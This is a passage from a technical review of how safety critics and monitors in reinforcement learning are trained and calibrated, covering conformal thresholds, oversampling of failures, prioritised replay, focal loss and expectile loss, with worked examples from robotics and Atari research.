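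CarCircle suggests how unstable such figures are. Working backwards as before, about 16% of its 6,000 steps were unsafe. At 300 steps an episode, at least four of the 20 episodes must have contained violations. Even one violating step in each of those four would give a normalised cost of at least 0.04 (0.2 per episode, divided by the limit of 5), but the cost for this task in the paper's main results is 0.00, averaged over three training runs. The two tables probably come from different rollouts, in which case the same method produced few or no violations in one set and a fair number in the other.

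### The blocker in "Trial without Error"

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to push the false-negative rate close to zero. A person watched an agent learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and stopped every action that would cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined for each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The Blocker is a classifier, not a cost critic, since it does no bootstrapping and learns from human judgements made before the outcome. This avoids the problem with hindsight labels because the judgements don't depend on what the agent does next.

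The researchers set the threshold by hand. They started with a very low one, which blocked far too much, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. They aimed for no misses and accepted false alarms in return.

The paper reports the number of catastrophes, not a false-negative rate. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes occurred after the Blocker took over, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, which is a harder test because such an agent keeps trying. The Blocker's training data contained only 120 catastrophes, about one in 166 observations. Even if those 120 had been independent and unseen in training, catching them all would by itself have supported an upper limit of only about 2.5% (3/120) on the miss rate.

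Results were worse in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. This could happen in many ways, and dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the level for more points. An early Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to stand in the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that this position looked too unlike the training examples for the Blocker to recognise.

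They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. Deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. The death rate with the retrained Blocker was therefore 2% of the rate without oversight, but this is not a false-negative rate, because the agents attempted fatal actions at different rates. The episode does show how misleading a figure from held-out data can be. The agent's search for reward also led it to the Blocker's errors, so the dangers it met later were not a random sample.

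Collecting failures is also slow. A trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculated that gathering 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days, at 0.8 seconds of human attention per frame.

### Setting the threshold from unsafe examples

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that replace the trial and error with a rule. They turn any score into a decision with a known error rate, assuming new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*.

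For a cost critic, the rule sets the threshold using the critic's values for n unsafe pairs it did not train on. If a new unsafe pair comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the other n. If the threshold is the lowest of the n values, the critic misses the new pair only if its value is below all of them, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). This is 1% with 99 examples. With 199 examples, using the second-lowest value also gives 1%, and a single outlier no longer determines the threshold.

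A false-negative rate of ε takes about 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. The algorithm from Luo, Zhao and colleagues is slightly more cautious and needs a few more. They recommend using about 50% more than the minimum in practice, because a threshold set with the bare minimum causes many false alarms. They also prove that, with n unsafe examples and a target false-negative rate of ε, a warning system that uses only the ranking cannot have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (1 + n)·ε, which is 50% for a 1% target and 49 examples.

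The rule needs no assumption about the critic's quality. In an experiment with a robot gripper, a neural network predicted whether a grasp would succeed, and failed grasps counted as unsafe. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. When random numbers replaced the network's predictions, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of the good grasps. With a critic distorted by class imbalance, the threshold would likewise limit misses but raise more false alarms.

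Class imbalance in the calibration data also does no harm, because the rule uses only unsafe examples. Deleting safe examples to raise the proportion of unsafe ones did not noticeably change the results.

One experiment on driving data used an existing program to predict where nearby vehicles would go. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user actually came too close. The experiment used one trajectory from each recorded scene so that the examples would not be near-copies of each other. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, the false-negative rate came within one or two percentage points of the target, and false alarms stayed well below 1%. Results were similar with about 50 unsafe examples from a second dataset, released by the ride-hailing company Lyft.

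These are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and the guarantee is also an average, so a single calibration set can give a worse threshold. With 99 examples and the threshold at the lowest value, the true false-negative rate is above 1% in 37% of cases (0.99⁹⁹) and above 3% in about 5% of cases. The same 99 examples therefore support a bound of 1% on average or, by the 3/n rule, about 3% with 95% confidence.

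Luo, Zhao and colleagues describe the variance between splits in their driving results as very low, but at a target of 4% on the Lyft data it was 0.0019, a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. That is as large as the rate itself, though part of the spread comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test set. They also say their method needs about 1/ε examples, compared with 1/ε² for standard methods. The difference is smaller for a critic with very few misses, because the 3/n rule needs about 3/ε.

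### When the policy changes

The guarantee holds for new unsafe cases that resemble the calibration cases. A learning agent routinely breaks that condition because each update changes which states it visits and which actions it proposes. Training against the critic also draws the policy towards unsafe actions the critic misses, as in the earlier two-action example. The Road Runner agent found the unsafe actions that the Blocker missed in the same way.

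Simply calibrating again after each update doesn't fix the problem, because the new threshold changes the agent's behaviour once more. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, studied this loop in planners that keep a safety margin around the predicted path of other road users. A car that drives differently makes pedestrians walk differently, which changes the margin the car needs. Their repair is to recalibrate in every round and then add an allowance for the size of the coming policy change:

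new margin = calibrated margin + κ · |new margin − old margin|

κ bounds how much the prediction errors can grow for each metre the margin changes. In a test with simulated drones, the first margin was 8 metres, the calibrated margin was about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6, so the equation gives a new margin of 3.82 metres. The margin therefore came down in steps, reaching about 1 metre by the fifth round.

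In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the target was to keep 90% of the pedestrian's paths inside the predicted region. When the planner recalibrated each round without the allowance, the share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had settled. The share also fell to nearly zero when the planner calibrated only once. With the allowance, the share stayed at the target throughout. In the drone test, all the methods, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided every collision because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and the shift was small.

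*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to another family of safety controllers. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead looks for a margin that is still right once everyone's behaviour has settled in response to it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and builds on methods that give more weight to calibration cases the new policy is more likely to meet, though these weights are hard to work out when states have many dimensions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that methods that seek a settled margin, as *Who Moved My Distribution?* does, guarantee convergence but not safety after each update, and that methods that adjust the threshold during operation control only the long-run average of errors.

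The allowance requires an initial margin that is known to be safe and a trustworthy bound on how strongly others react to a change of policy. The formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to reach 95% confidence also needs a lot of data when the target failure rate is low. They used 200 to 1,000 rollouts per round for a 10% target, but the formula would need about 15,000 for a 1% target.

Their guarantee also covers all rollouts together, not the dangerous ones separately. If it allows 10% of rollouts to fail and only 5% contain a real danger, a system could fail in every dangerous rollout and still meet the guarantee. To bound the false-negative rate itself, the calibration has to use only unsafe cases, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues did, and it needs new ones each time the policy changes.

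## Does replaying failures more often reduce the misses?

A calibrated threshold can limit a critic's misses, but it makes a poor critic raise many false alarms. Many systems instead try to improve the critic by training it on failures more often than they occur. This is called oversampling, and the usual way to do it is to keep two replay buffers:

1. When an episode ends in a violation, the system copies the violating transition into an unsafe buffer, usually with the steps that led up to it.
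2. All other transitions go into a safe buffer.
3. For each update, the system draws a fixed share of the batch, say half, from the unsafe buffer and the rest from the safe one.
4. The critic trains on the mixed batch as usual.

With an even split, every batch of 256 contains 128 unsafe examples, even when violations are so rare that most ordinary batches contain none.

For a bootstrapped critic, putting the steps before a crash in the unsafe buffer matters as much as putting the crash there. In the earlier example, a cost signal took about 3,900 updates to travel back ten steps through a buffer of 100,000 transitions. If the unsafe buffer holds only the crash transitions, the run-up stays in the safe buffer, which supplies half as many draws, so the signal takes about 7,800 updates. If the unsafe buffer instead holds the ten-step run-ups to 100 crashes (1,000 transitions), each transition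 is drawn about once every 8 updates, and the signal takes about 80.

### Intrinsic fear and its successors

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of the method. Its game-playing agents kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the replay buffer, so the network forgets the danger and the policy can drift back towards it. A larger penalty does not help, because the penalty leaves the buffer with the example.

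Their remedy was a fear model, a separate network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps, where k is called the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. Each update of the fear model draws half its states from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. The agent then subtracts λ·F(s′) from its learning target for an action, where F(s′) is the fear model's prediction for the next state and λ sets its weight. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

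The fear model classifies states without bootstrapping, so it is not strictly a cost critic. It worked best with a fairly large radius. When the radius was too small, the model learned to flag only states from which the catastrophe was already inevitable.

Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life in several Atari games as a catastrophe. Their agent earned more reward than the standard one in Seaquest, and more reward with fewer catastrophes in Asteroids. The largest gain was in Freeway. The experiments compared whole agents, so they do not separate the effect of even batches from the effect of the fear penalty itself.

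They also prove that errors in the fear model do limited harm if it trains on enough samples. However, the proof bounds the model's error on the states the final agent visits by assuming that the training samples come from those states. The model actually trains on an even mix of old danger states and old safe states, which is a different distribution, so the theorem does not cover the oversampling.

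Ju and colleagues use a similar design for the critic of their simulated four-legged robot. A setting called ρ⁺ gives the share of each batch that comes from the safe buffer. They set it to 0.2, so a batch of 256 contains 51 safe states and 205 unsafe ones. An unsafe state n steps before the failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ in the loss, because a state long before a fall is less certain to have caused it. The weight is 0.77 at 5 steps and 0.28 at 25. (They recommend looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, although their list of settings gives 5.)

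They fix the share so that the critic doesn't forget old failures as new ones become rare. They give no argument for 0.2 in particular and did not test it. The only setting they varied systematically was the prediction horizon.

### Failures in a shared buffer

Recovery RL and MESA both depend on recorded failures, but neither fixes the share of failures in each batch. Thananjeyan and colleagues put the pre-training data in one buffer, add each new transition, and draw random batches of 1,000 to train the critic. In the block task, the first batches hold about 18 violations each. If the buffer reached its limit of 100,000 transitions with no new violations, the average would fall to 3.6 per batch. A batch of 1,000 would still contain at least one violation 97% of the time, compared with about 60% for a batch of 256, so large batches partly make up for the lack of a fixed share.

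Removing the pre-training hurt Recovery RL much more than switching off the later updates to the critic and the recovery policy. This supports having failure data before learning starts, but it does not show how often to replay that data.

Luo and colleagues also draw random batches in MESA. They count about 14,000 violations among 400,000 transitions (3.5%) for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 113,000 among 400,000 (28%) for Ant, a four-legged one. These counts conflict with their explanation that the critic is pessimistic at first because the datasets "largely consist of constraint violations". The policies that collected the data may explain more of the pessimism. They were random or only partly trained, so many steps without a violation probably led to one soon afterwards.

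Both papers also shrank their datasets, which reduces the number of violations while leaving their share roughly the same. MESA's performance on HalfCheetah held up with a quarter of the data from the new environment, or about 600 violations, and fell with an eighth, or about 300. Recovery RL's performance on the block task similarly fell once the data held fewer than about 18 violations. The smaller datasets also had fewer safe examples, so these results don't isolate the effect of having fewer violations. But they fit the earlier point that the number of failures matters more than their share, and replaying failures changes only the share.

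### How oversampling distorts the estimate

Take one state-action pair, and suppose that a violation follows it with true probability p. Among n records of this pair, pn end in a violation and (1 − p)n do not. If the system draws the violating records w times as often as the others, the critic learns the average of the altered sample:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 1% and w = 99, both terms in the denominator are 0.99, so q is 50%. Equivalently, oversampling multiplies the odds of a violation by w.

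| True risk | Learned at w = 9 | Learned at w = 99 | Learned at w = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| **1%** | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| **10%** | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| **100%** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The factor w depends on the share of unsafe examples in the batch, s, and their share in all stored data, r:

w = [ s / (1 − s) ] · [ (1 − r) / r ]

With the 80% that Ju and colleagues use, and 1% of stored states unsafe, w is 396 before applying the smaller weights for distant failures. A critic threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to a true risk of 1/(1 + w), or about 0.25%.

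Even if unsafe states make up a fixed share of each batch, w rises as they become rarer in the stored data. Suppose they fall from 5% of the stored data to 0.1% as the policy improves. If 80% of each batch is unsafe, w rises from 76 to 3,996, and the true risk at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 1.3% to 0.025%, which makes the same threshold about 50 times stricter. Sampling this many unsafe states pushes the predicted probabilities far from the observed frequencies. Ju and colleagues suggest that their unsafe buffer helps to keep the critic calibrated, but it may only prevent forgetting. The 0.95ⁿ weights reduce w by a factor of less than four over 25 steps.

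The table also shows that a larger w raises every uncertain estimate but never changes their order. For a critic that fits every pair exactly, oversampling therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold, with fewer misses and more false alarms. It improves the trade-off between them only if it improves training, for instance by making the updates less noisy or getting a small network to use more of its capacity on dangerous states.

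Inflated risk estimates are harder to correct in a penalty than in a filter, because a penalty has no threshold to adjust. With w = 99, a fear model gives a state with a 1% risk half the penalty of a state certain to lead to catastrophe, so the agent may avoid useful states that are nearly safe.

### Repeating outcomes or repeating situations

The distortion comes from selecting records by how they ended. In the earlier example, wind pushes a drone into a wall on 3% of close flights, or 30 out of 1,000. Replaying those 30 about 32 times as often as the other 970 makes the critic learn a risk of about 50%. Replaying all 1,000 flights 32 times as often leaves the estimate at 3%.

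The second approach selects transitions by state and action, regardless of outcome. This focuses training on dangerous situations without exaggerating the danger. Recovery RL's pre-training data for the navigation tasks worked similarly, because steering the agent into obstacles produced many dangerous state-action pairs without changing what followed each one.

Selecting by outcome is also harmless if the outcome is certain, because when p is 0 or 1 the formula returns p for any w. In practice, outcomes that seem certain in principle can be random for the critic. The robot's sensors may miss a patch of ice, and its policy may choose later actions partly at random. The network also gives neighbouring states similar estimates, even when their outcomes differ.

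The braking car from earlier shows the effect of blurring. With 50 safe examples for each crash and a threshold of 0.1, the critic raised the alarm 3.5 metres inside the 40-metre stopping distance. Counting each crash 50 times balances the safe and crash examples, but at the same threshold it turns the 3.5 metres of misses into 4 metres of false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would put the oversampled critic's boundary at exactly 40 metres, but a threshold of 1/51, about 0.02, would do the same for the original critic without oversampling.

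For a bootstrapped critic, the bias also depends on which record carries the cost of a violation. In the recursion for the safety Q-function, a record that starts in a violating state always has a target of 1, so repeating it adds no bias. The chance event, whether the wind pushed the drone into the wall, is in the previous record. Other systems attach the cost to the action that caused the violation, so the repeated record contains the chance event and the formula applies.

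Storing the whole run-up to each crash in the unsafe buffer moves the cost signal back in 80 updates rather than 7,800, but it causes the same distortion, because run-ups that ended well go into the other buffer. Bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states. With a discount of 0.97, a drone that is certain to reach the windy spot in ten steps should have a value of about 0.02. If the critic has learned a 50% chance of a crash there, that value becomes 0.37.

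### Undoing the distortion

When w is known, solving the formula for p recovers the true risk:

p = q / ( q + w·(1 − q) )

This correction works for classifiers such as the fear model if the classifier's own estimate is accurate. It is very sensitive to small errors in outputs near 1. With w = 396, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a true risk of 20% and an output of 0.999 to 72%. Errors in lower outputs matter much less, since 0.5 corresponds to 0.25% and 0.1 to 0.03%. Heavy oversampling therefore helps to distinguish very small risks from each other but makes it harder to distinguish a moderate risk from a near-certain one.

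A bootstrapped critic cannot use this correction on its final output, because the distortion enters at several steps and mixes with discounted values from later states. The correction has to happen during training, through importance sampling, which multiplies each example's loss by its natural frequency divided by its sampled frequency. If violations are 0.1% of the data and half the batch, each violation has a weight of 0.002 and each safe example a weight of about 2. The average update is then the same as under ordinary sampling, so the remaining benefit is less noise, because each batch contains 128 violations with small weights, where an ordinary batch might contain one or none.

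Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015, chooses what to repeat from the critic's errors and needs no unsafe buffer. Each stored transition i has an error δᵢ, the gap between the critic's estimate and its target when the critic last trained on it. The method draws the transition with probability

P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / Σₖ |δₖ|^α

where α sets how strongly the errors matter, and a small constant added to each error keeps every transition in play. Suppose a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains 100 violations, and the critic outputs 0.01 for everything. The error is 0.99 on the violations and 0.01 on the rest. With α = 1, violations make up 9% of the draws, 90 times their natural share. As the critic learns them, their errors shrink and the method draws them less often.

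Prioritised replay partly suits a bootstrapped critic. A transition five steps before a crash has a small error until the critic assigns a high value to the next transition. Its error then jumps, and the method replays it. The method can therefore follow the cost signal back from the crash, but it cannot identify dangerous transitions that the signal has not yet reached.

Random outcomes cause more trouble. A critic that correctly gives the drone near the wall a risk of 3% has an error of 0.97 whenever the drone hits the wall and 0.03 whenever it does not. The method would replay the hits 32 times as often and push the estimate up. For squared error with α = 1, the estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

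p·(1 − q)² = (1 − p)·q²

For p = 3%, this gives q ≈ 15%. The standard remedy is again an importance weight, (1 / (N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. Setting β = 1 cancels the distortion completely, but users commonly start with a lower β and raise it to 1 during training, so early estimates stay too high.

Any oversampling scheme has the same average effect as some change to the loss. Drawing example i with probability P(i) gives the same average update as drawing uniformly from all N examples and multiplying the example's gradient by N·P(i). If examples are drawn in proportion to their absolute error, for instance, a squared-error loss produces average gradients that grow with the square of the error, as those of a cubed-error loss do. Scott Fujimoto and colleagues published a general form of this equivalence in 2020.

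### Learning from failing and random pairs

A "safe" label is harder to justify than an "unsafe" one, because a dangerous action often does not lead to failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) avoids safe labels by training a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs in failing runs from pairs drawn at random from all runs, including the failing ones.

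Suppose a pair occurs n times in the data, pn of them in failing runs. The classifier trains on pn copies labelled "failing" and n copies labelled "random", so its best output is:

F = pn / (pn + n) = p / (p + 1)

Zhang and Guo use Bayes' rule to derive the risk p = F / (1 − F) from the output F. A pair that always fails appears equally often under both labels, so its output is 0.5. An output above 0.5 would mean a risk above 100%, so the method limits outputs to between 0 and 0.5.

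The derivation requires failing pairs to appear in their natural proportion. Suppose 1% of pairs come from failing runs, but the training batches contain equal numbers of failing and random pairs. Failing pairs then appear 100 times too often, which makes F / (1 − F) 100 times too high. A pair with an average risk of 1% would get an output of 0.5 and a predicted risk of 100%, and every riskier pair would also get a predicted risk of 100%. The training objective includes a factor for the natural proportion, but Zhang and Guo do not explain how they estimate it. Like the inverse formula, the contrastive method works only if the sampling factor is known.

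Their algorithm also stores only the pair on which the cost occurred, although the derivation covers every pair in a failing run. If the implementation follows the algorithm, the classifier learns to recognise the last step before a violation, and any earlier warning comes from generalisation.

The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted risk, and a training run stops early if the next action's risk exceeds 0.9. On four simulated robots, the method achieved high returns with far fewer violations than two penalty methods. It roughly matched a method that plans with a learned simulator. It did better on two robots and slightly worse on the other two, where it needed more unsafe examples at the start. Zhang and Guo trained a classifier, not a bootstrapped cost critic, and they report returns and violations but no false-negative rate. They did not compare it with an ordinary classifier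 trained on safe and unsafe labels, so the experiments do not show what the contrastive form contributes.

### A few failures, many times

Replaying stored failures more often gives the critic no new failures to learn from. With 100 stored unsafe states and 205 unsafe draws per batch, the critic trains on each state about twice per update, or 20,000 times in 10,000 updates. A large network can memorise those 100 states, classifying them all correctly while still missing a new failure. In the braking example, the furthest of five recorded crashes starts on average at 33 metres, and replaying the crashes does not change that distance. Ju and colleagues penalise steep changes in the critic's output, which should make memorising harder, but they did not test for overfitting to repeated failures.

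One alternative is to find more unsafe examples in data labelled safe. Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, did this for monitors that read short windows of sensor data from drones and a four-legged robot. In the drone data, safe windows outnumbered unsafe ones by about 76 to 1. A first network scored how erratic the behaviour in each window was, for instance from abrupt changes of heading. The researchers then expressed each score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average safe window, and changed a "safe" label to "unsafe" with probability

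max( tanh(z − τ), 0 )

The function tanh rises smoothly towards 1, and τ is a cut-off. With τ = 2, a window with z = 3 has a 76% chance of getting a new label, and a window with z below 2 keeps its old label. The added examples are different windows, not copies of old failures.

They compared relabelling with other rebalancing methods using the same safety predictor. On the drone data, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe windows caught, was 0.801, compared with 0.631 for the best alternative. On data from a robot that could get stuck in forest terrain, it was 0.522, compared with 0.499. On the drone data, the relabelled predictor also scored a randomly chosen unsafe window above a randomly chosen safe one 97.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the best alternative. This measure does not depend on the threshold, so the gain is more than the shift that oversampling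 alone would produce.

An F1 score also puts an upper limit on the false-negative rate. Even with perfect precision, a monitor must catch at least F1 / (2 − F1) of the unsafe windows to reach a given F1. If the scores treat "unsafe" as the positive class, the drone monitor missed at most 33% of unsafe windows and the robot monitor at most 65%. The actual rates could be much lower, in which case the monitors raised more false alarms.

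The improvement depends on how well erratic behaviour indicates danger, and Ayotunde and colleagues found only a moderate correlation. They point out that a drone can fly smoothly and still be too close to an obstacle. Relabelling adds no examples of that danger, and it teaches the monitor to treat some erratic but safe flights as unsafe. Their monitor is also a supervised classifier rather than a cost critic, so it doesn't pass costs back to earlier states, and no policy changes in response to its errors.

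### Misses measured with an oversampled critic

The comparison with SafeFall described earlier gives error rates for a critic trained on batches that were 80% unsafe. Ju and colleagues trained that critic on flat ground, then pushed the simulated robot at random on flat and uneven ground. In the table, "unsafe" is again the positive class.

| | Ground | Oversampled critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
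| **False-negative rate** | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| **False-alarm rate** | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| **Average warning before a fall** | Flat | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| | Uneven | 25 steps | 17 steps |

Heavy oversampling should produce fewer misses, more false alarms and earlier warnings. On flat ground, the average warning came 30 steps ahead, which is longer than the recommended horizon of 25, so the critic must sometimes have flagged states that count as safe under its own labels. But the same pattern could come from the system's use of five critics, because it relies on the most pessimistic 40% of them, which also raises its estimates of danger. SafeFall also differs in its labels, since it marks only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe.

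The paper's accuracy figures do not fit the error rates. Overall accuracy must lie between the share of unsafe cases judged correctly and the share of safe cases judged correctly. For the oversampled critic, it should be at least 92% on flat ground and 82% on uneven ground, but the paper reports 62% and 58%. Reading the errors as shares of all cases would give 85% and 76%, which also do not match. At least one set of figures must use a different basis, perhaps whole episodes instead of the last five steps.

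The critic's misses more than doubled when the ground changed from flat to uneven, while its false alarms decreased slightly. The share of failures in the training batches was the same in both tests, so any protection from replaying flat-ground falls carried over only partly to falls on uneven ground. Isolating the effect of replay would require training the same critic at several values of ρ⁺, including the natural share, and comparing the misses at equal false-alarm rates.

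## Do class weights and focal loss reduce the misses?

Oversampling changes how often a critic trains on a violation. Reweighting leaves the batches alone and changes how much each example counts in the loss. The simplest form is weighted cross-entropy. If q is the critic's output for a pair, and y is 1 when a violation followed and 0 when none did, the loss for that example is:

−[ w·y·log q + (1 − y)·log(1 − q) ]

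With w = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger w penalizes a miss more than a false alarm. If the critic fits every pair exactly, the weight multiplies its estimated odds of a violation by w, the same distortion that comes from replaying violations w times as often.

Class weights make the updates noisier than oversampling does. If 0.1% of the examples are violations, a weight of 999 on each violation makes the two classes count equally overall. About 77% of batches of 256 contain no violation, though, and in a batch with exactly one, that example has about 80% of the total weight. A balanced oversampled batch spreads half the total weight over 128 violations.

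### Focal loss

Focal loss weights each example by how badly the network currently does on it. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for object detection, where almost every candidate region of an image is background. The loss is:

−α·(1 − p)^κ·log p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, α is a constant weight, and the exponent κ sets how strongly the loss down-weights examples the network already gets right. Most papers write κ as γ, but here γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0 and α = 1, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

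Suppose a critic trains on 9,990 safe examples and 10 unsafe ones. It gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.99 on each safe example and p = 0.1 on each unsafe one, so it gets the safe examples right and misses the unsafe ones.

| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **One safe example** | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
| **One unsafe example** | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| **All 9,990 safe examples** | 100.4 | 0.01 |
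| **All 10 unsafe examples** | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| **Safe share of the total** | 81% | 0.05% |

The gradient of the loss, which drives training, shows the same pattern as the loss itself. Safe examples contribute 92% of the total gradient magnitude at the sigmoid's input under cross-entropy and 0.3% under focal loss.

A class weight of 999 would also cut the safe examples' share of the loss, to 0.4%. But it gives every safe example the same weight, whereas focal loss reduces the loss of easy examples much more than that of difficult ones. If the critic gives a car that stopped from 41 metres a 60% chance of crashing, the correct label has probability p = 0.4 and the focal loss is 0.33, over 300,000 times that of an easy safe example. Difficult examples tend to lie near the boundary, so focal loss directs training there as well as towards the rare class, but it cannot add examples where none exist.

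### The price in calibration

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a classifier at the minimum of the focal loss picks the most likely class, but its output generally isn't the true probability. If a pair has a 5% risk and the critic correctly outputs 0.05, focal loss with κ = 2 multiplies the loss of the safe outcomes by 0.05² (0.0025) and that of the unsafe outcomes by 0.95² (about 0.9). The unsafe outcomes then dominate and push the output up to about 0.25, where the expected loss is lowest.

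| True risk | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.1% | 7% |
| **1%** | 1% | 15% |
| **5%** | 5% | 25% |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% |
| **95%** | 95% | 75% |
| **99%** | 99% | 85% |

Focal loss pulls every estimate towards 50%, so its effect on misses depends on the threshold. An output of 0.1 corresponds to a true risk of 0.26%, which makes a threshold of 0.1 about 38 times stricter than a true 10% cutoff. A threshold of 0.5 still corresponds to a true risk of 50%. A threshold of 0.9 lets through anything with a true risk below 99.7%, so focal loss causes more misses at thresholds above 0.5.

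The constant α can make this worse. For object detection, Lin and colleagues gave the rare class a weight of 0.25 and the common class 0.75, because κ = 2 had already suppressed the common class so much. With those defaults and a threshold of 0.5, a critic would pass any pair whose true risk is below 75%.

Since focal loss preserves the order of the risks, the distortion is reversible. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived the inverse. For two classes, with η as the true risk:

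η = h(q) / ( h(q) + h(1 − q) ), where h(v) = v / [ (1 − v)^κ − κ·(1 − v)^(κ−1)·v·log v ]

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. In tests on images, it made the probabilities much more accurate on a large set of house numbers but less accurate on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of everyday photographs. It worked less well with less data or a larger network. Large networks tend to push their outputs too close to 0 and 1. Focal loss pulls the outputs towards 50%, which cancels part of that error, so using the formula to undo the pull does harm. The same would probably happen with a large critic trained on a few dozen failures.

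Some methods need accurate probabilities. *TraCeS* (2025) trains a model to judge whether whole trajectories are acceptable, and requires the policy to produce acceptable ones with at least a set probability. It uses plain cross-entropy, which is minimized by the true probability if the model is flexible enough. With focal loss at κ = 2, the model would assign a probability of 85% to trajectories that were acceptable 99% of the time, so a policy that produced them would appear to break a 95% requirement that it met.

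### Hindsight labels and bootstrapped targets

Focal loss needs a correct class for each example, and hindsight labels provide one by recording whether a violation followed within the time limit. These labels stay fixed during training, so focal loss distorts each output once, and a single correction at the end can remove the distortion.

Srinivasan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead because a classifier can learn whether one step is safe, but estimating the probability of a failure at any later time requires reasoning over many steps. Bootstrapping produces targets such as 0.74, which belong to neither class. Focal loss can treat 0.74 as 74% unsafe and 26% safe, but it distorts the critic's output. That output then enters the target for the previous step, where the loss distorts it again.

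The table follows two actions backwards with γ = 0.97 and κ = 2. The first action always causes a violation on the next step, and the second causes one 1% of the time. The critic is assumed to reach the minimum of its loss at every step.

| Steps before the outcome | Certain violation: true value | Focal estimate | 1% violation: true value | Focal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
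| **2** | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| **3** | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.009 | 0.43 |
| **4** | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.009 | 0.47 |

Four steps back, the critic's outputs for a certain crash and a 1% risk of one are nearly the same. Plain cross-entropy on the same targets doesn't have this problem, because it is minimized when the prediction equals the average target.

Some recent work turns the safety critic back into a classifier. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) argues that predicting a sum of future costs is needlessly hard when the only question is whether a trajectory ever becomes unsafe. Its constraint function is negative on a violation and positive otherwise, and the critic learns only the sign of the lowest future value. Ju and colleagues train their classifier with weighted cross-entropy, but the weights for unsafe examples never exceed 1, so the loss never favours the rare class and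 all the rebalancing comes from the sampling.

Focal loss carries a different risk with hindsight labels because it concentrates on examples that the critic gets wrong, and some of those have misleading labels, like the car that could still have stopped but crashed because the driver braked late. Such labels become more common as the time limit grows. Ju and colleagues found that a limit of 50 steps tended to do worse than 25 when they pushed the robot harder, and they give noisier supervision as one reason.

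### Counterparts for regression

A critic that trains on squared error can use an asymmetric loss. If δ is the target minus the estimate, the expectile loss is:

τ·δ² when the estimate is too low, and (1 − τ)·δ² when it is too high

With τ = 0.9, expectile loss penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to a class weight of τ/(1 − τ) = 9, so the critic estimates a true 1% risk as about 8%. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues popularised the loss in offline reinforcement learning in 2021, using it to estimate the reward of the best actions in a dataset.

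Expectile loss suits bootstrapping better than focal loss. If every record of a state-action pair has the same target, the loss is zero when the estimate equals that target, whatever τ is. The certain violation in the table above would therefore keep its true value at every step. Only targets that vary raise the estimate. They may vary because the environment is random or because the policy chooses the next action at random. With τ close to 1, the critic approaches the worst target in its data.

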